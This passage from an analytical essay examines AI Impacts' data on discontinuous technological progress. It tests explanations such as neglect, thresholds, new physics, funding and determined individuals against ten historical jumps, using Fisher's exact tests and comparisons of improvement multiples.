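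In principle, narrower fields should also be jumpier, because jumps in different parts of a broad field average out. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of miles travelled per dollar, which should jump more for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and more for scooters than for transport as a whole.

Sempere checked this in his sample of 50 technologies after a researcher from AI Impacts raised it in the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He found big jumps in five of the 21 broad fields and seven of the 29 narrow ones, or 24% of each. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad fields. Sempere suggested that a broad field has more places where a jump can start, but each jump moves the whole field less. His classifications are impressions, so this is only weak evidence that the width of a field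 doesn't matter much.

### Effort and uneven discoveries

Another proposal from the same discussion is that two things determine how jumpy a field is: how much effort people put into it and how uneven the available discoveries are. If the discoveries were the same, more effort would make progress smoother. But if there is nothing to find between a small improvement and an enormous one, even a very large effort will end in a jump.

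For each of the ten events, we can ask whether more work beforehand would have produced intermediate records. A version of the superconductor with less oxygen could have set one, and so could a successful cruise missile. The atomic bomb is the opposite case, since even one that fizzled would have been thousands of years ahead of the trend.

By this test, effort mattered most for the pyramid, the second cable and the superconductor, because somebody who wanted the record could have made an intermediate version of each. Somebody could also have built a ship between the *Great Eastern* and its predecessors in size, but hardly anybody wanted one.

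The proposal is more realistic than one based on effort alone, but harder to refute. Usually nobody can measure how uneven the undiscovered possibilities are, so when many people work on a measure, a supporter can attribute smooth progress to their effort and jumps to uneven discoveries. The missile is a useful exception, because its minimum speed was known from physics in advance.

### Features and performance

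AI Impacts did not measure how much effort went into improving each metric. Its closest evidence is a sorting of its 38 trends into three groups: features, such as a ship's size; performance proxies, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day; and value proxies, which also account for cost.

Sixteen of the trends are features of products that people use. Grace reports that these averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. For jumps of at least a century, the averages were 2 and 0.3. The six performance proxies for products had two jumps in total, neither of them large, and the three value proxies had none. These counts include jumps that AI Impacts did not consider robust.

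AI Impacts has a theoretical reason to expect smoother progress in what people value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, and the best gun so far reached 100. Gunmakers would be willing to make a gun that passed the threshold even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much. The top bullet speed might jump fivefold, but buyers would get little more for their money. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons support this argument, since their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump.

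*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* makes a similar point about the Paris Gun. Germany was in an arms race, but the essay argues that it was much easier to build a weapon that did well on a fairly unimportant measure than one that transformed warfare.

This pattern resembles the neglect claim, but the labels are a poor proxy for effort. They describe how close a measure is to the purpose of an activity, and people can work very hard on something that is only a feature. The published totals imply that AI Impacts classed superconducting temperature as a feature, although physicists had openly pursued higher temperatures for decades. They also imply that it classed transatlantic message speed as a product feature, although governments were paying mail lines for faster crossings. Chess ratings measure exactly what chess programmers want, but most of those programmers had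 little money.

Being a feature doesn't explain the whole difference either, because the eight technical features, such as the brightness of the strongest light, averaged only one jump each. Trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, according to Grace. Product features may jump more partly because a rich buyer can order a larger object but not a higher superconducting temperature. Grace also notes that product features are relatively easy to measure, which makes their jumps easier to find.

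### Whether the difference could be luck

The figures for large jumps form a table with two rows and two columns.

| | At least one large jump | No large jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Other trends | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 38 |

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split this uneven if the labels had nothing to do with jumps. Imagine writing the 38 trends on cards, marking the 15 with a large jump, shuffling the cards and dealing 16 of them. The chance that exactly k of the 16 are marked is:

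C(15, k) × C(23, 16 − k) ÷ C(38, 16)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cards from n. Adding the results for every k from 11 to 15 gives 0.0023, or about one chance in 440.

The evidence that product features jump more is weaker than it looks, because the test assumes that the 38 trends are independent and many of them overlap. The 11 product features with a large jump include four measures of building height, two of ship size and three of speed across the Atlantic. Djoser's pyramid alone produced a large jump in several of the height measures.

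If we count each of those groups once, about five of eight areas with product features had a large jump, compared with four of 11 other areas. The same test then gives a chance of about one in four. The exact figure depends on how we sort the areas, but it is much higher than one in 440.

We can also apply the test to by-products, which are closer to what the neglect claim is about. The ten jumps come from seven areas: buildings, ships, bridges, altitude, speed across the Atlantic, explosives and superconductors. For comparison, the table includes the six smooth trends whose funding and competitors are described above: accelerators, telecommunications, chess, aircraft speed, syphilis and slow light.

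| | Large jump | No large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Metric was mostly a by-product | 4 | 0 |
| People were aiming at the metric | 3 | 6 |

If by-products were no more likely to jump, the chance that all four would fall in the first column is:

C(7, 4) ÷ C(13, 4) = 35 ÷ 715 ≈ 0.049

This is just under one in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the result depends on the Paris Gun. If the missing balloons move altitude into the second column, the chance of a split at least as favourable to the claim rises to 0.22. Anyone who sorts these trends already knows which ones jumped, and the six smooth trends were not chosen at random from the 26 available.

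Few people were working on the metric, and spending little, in only one of the seven areas with jumps (building height) and one of the six smooth trends (slow light). Neglect in this plain sense was therefore about equally common in both groups, which leaves no real difference to test.

### How the sample and the yardstick favour some jumps

According to a researcher's comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, AI Impacts measured a technology only if somebody had suggested it as a possible jump and it then looked promising after some brief research. The often-quoted figure that 32% of trends had a large, robust jump covers only these technologies.

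The ten events are not independent, so they provide less evidence than ten separate tests would. Four of them (the two cables, the flight and the missile) come from three trends in speed across the Atlantic. The first cable and the flight both broke records set by steamships, so anything unusual about how ships improved affects both. The second cable's jump also depends on the first cable's speed.

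Some jumps may also reflect the difficulty of fitting a curve. Grace found jumps in all ten of the trends that AI Impacts had treated as linear at some times and exponential at others. About half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape had jumps.

The biggest difficulty is the yardstick itself, because the same improvement counts as more years if earlier progress was slow. For a metric that grows by a constant percentage, this is how large an immediate improvement must be to equal a century of progress:

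| Earlier growth per year | Improvement worth 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 2.7 times |
| 5% | about 130 times |
| 20% | about 83 million times |

A metric growing at 20% a year can hardly ever make a large jump, no matter how few people are working on it, whereas one growing at 0.4% a year can make a large jump without doubling.

Plain multiples give a very different ranking of the ten events. The atomic bomb beat the old record by a factor of about 2,500, the second cable by 78, the missile by 35 and the first cable by 32. The other six improved their records at most about sixfold, and the bridge did not quite double the old record.

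The four largest multiples were all in metrics that people were trying to raise. The four clear by-products (the pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, the bridge and the Paris Gun) are all in the lower group, and they count as large jumps mainly because earlier records had been rising so slowly. This is a serious problem for the by-product version of the claim.

Multiples are an imperfect measure too, because they depend on what is being measured. The *Great Eastern* was six times the size of earlier ships by tonnage but less than twice as long. Multiples also ignore slow earlier progress, which may be a result of neglect, and they would then hide part of what the claim is supposed to explain. But if enormous easy gains build up in by-products, we would expect at least one of the four to have improved enormously in ordinary terms, and none did.

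### Thresholds, new physics, money and determined people

Thresholds played a part in seven of the ten events. The aeroplane, the missile and the first cable had to cross an ocean. The *Great Eastern* needed room for enough coal to reach Australia, and the Paris Gun's shells had to reach Paris. The bridge had to span the Hudson without a pier in the middle, and the bomb needed a critical mass. The pyramid, the second cable and the superconductor had no obvious threshold.

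This is more events than clearly fit any reading of neglect, and thresholds also help explain how large the jumps were.

But thresholds are common, and many produce no jump. Every transatlantic cable since 1956 also had to span the ocean, and AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in their total bandwidth. The earlier record holders had already crossed the ocean. A threshold produces a large jump only if the technology that passes it is much better than whatever held the record before. Thresholds, like neglected methods, are also easy to find once one knows about the jump. Grace asked whether the pattern was common but left the question open.

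New physics could explain only the jumps from the atomic bomb and the superconductor. Grace wasn't sure whether discoveries in basic science make jumps more likely or are just numerous enough that some would appear among the jumps anyway. She counted roughly 70 twentieth-century discoveries of similar importance in a list that also included penicillin, which produced no jump that AI Impacts could find. The eight trends she describes as related to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps either. New physics can therefore produce a jump that earlier competition would not have prevented, but most new physics does not produce one.

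Spending rose suddenly before both the bomb and the missile. One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* recalled that several of AI Impacts' jumps had come from sudden investment. Another argued that jumps of this kind should be counted separately from technological ones, because people can often judge in advance whether anyone could increase spending that fast.

For the bomb and the missile, however, the extra money mainly made the jump happen sooner. Money better explains the size of the jump for the pyramid and the *Great Eastern*, because somebody paid for far more stone or iron than anyone had used before in a single structure or ship. Neither the pyramid nor the ship needed a new source of energy or a newly discovered effect.

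At least four events depended heavily on one determined person: Brunel for the *Great Eastern*, Field for both cables and Ammann for the bridge. Grace wondered whether the mid-nineteenth century was an unusually good time for lone dreamers with risky projects, which would help explain why the *Great Eastern* and the cables came so close together.

Determination cannot fully replace neglect as an explanation, though. Brunel could get so far ahead only because other shipbuilders had left so much room for improvement. Determined people also work in fields that progress smoothly. And because history tends to forget those who failed, a proper test of this explanation would require finding out how many people like Field tried without success.

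### Faster progress after a jump

A jump is often the start of a faster trend. By Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. Twenty trends had a jump of ten years or more, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. At most one of the 18 trends without such a jump had a sharp change. Grace warns that this was a quick look and that someone should check it before relying on it.

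Part of the pattern may come from the method. When growth speeds up, the first fast records are far above the old trend line, so AI Impacts can count them as jumps even if no single record is remarkable. The land speed record shows how much the count depends on the choice of trend line. Just after the first jet-propelled car, the record's growth increased from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years when it compared these records with a single straight line, but four moderate ones when it split the history into several lines.

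The neglect claim gives one reason to expect faster progress after a jump. Once people see that gains are available, more of them start looking, as happened with copper-oxide superconductors and nuclear weapons. But a new method can also improve faster than the old one because it has more room to improve. The commenter who objected to Christiano's idea of a field expected new ideas to change the pace of progress more often than they cause a jump, because their first versions are usually only a little better than what already exists. Other new ideas only maintain the existing pace, like the series of techniques chip designers have needed to keep shrinking transistors at the usual rate.

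The rate of progress after a jump may help separate the two explanations. If many people are using up easy gains that had been neglected, progress should slow again fairly soon. It slowed after seven years for the superconducting record and after about a century for the height of structures. Light intensity kept growing fast for 65 years after the argon flashes of 1943, which looks more like the result of a better method than of neglected gains.

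Building heights also show why a slowdown is hard to interpret. Later kings may have stopped building higher because they had used up the easy gains, or because they no longer wanted such large tombs. After the *Great Eastern*, shipbuilders did not rush to build larger ships.
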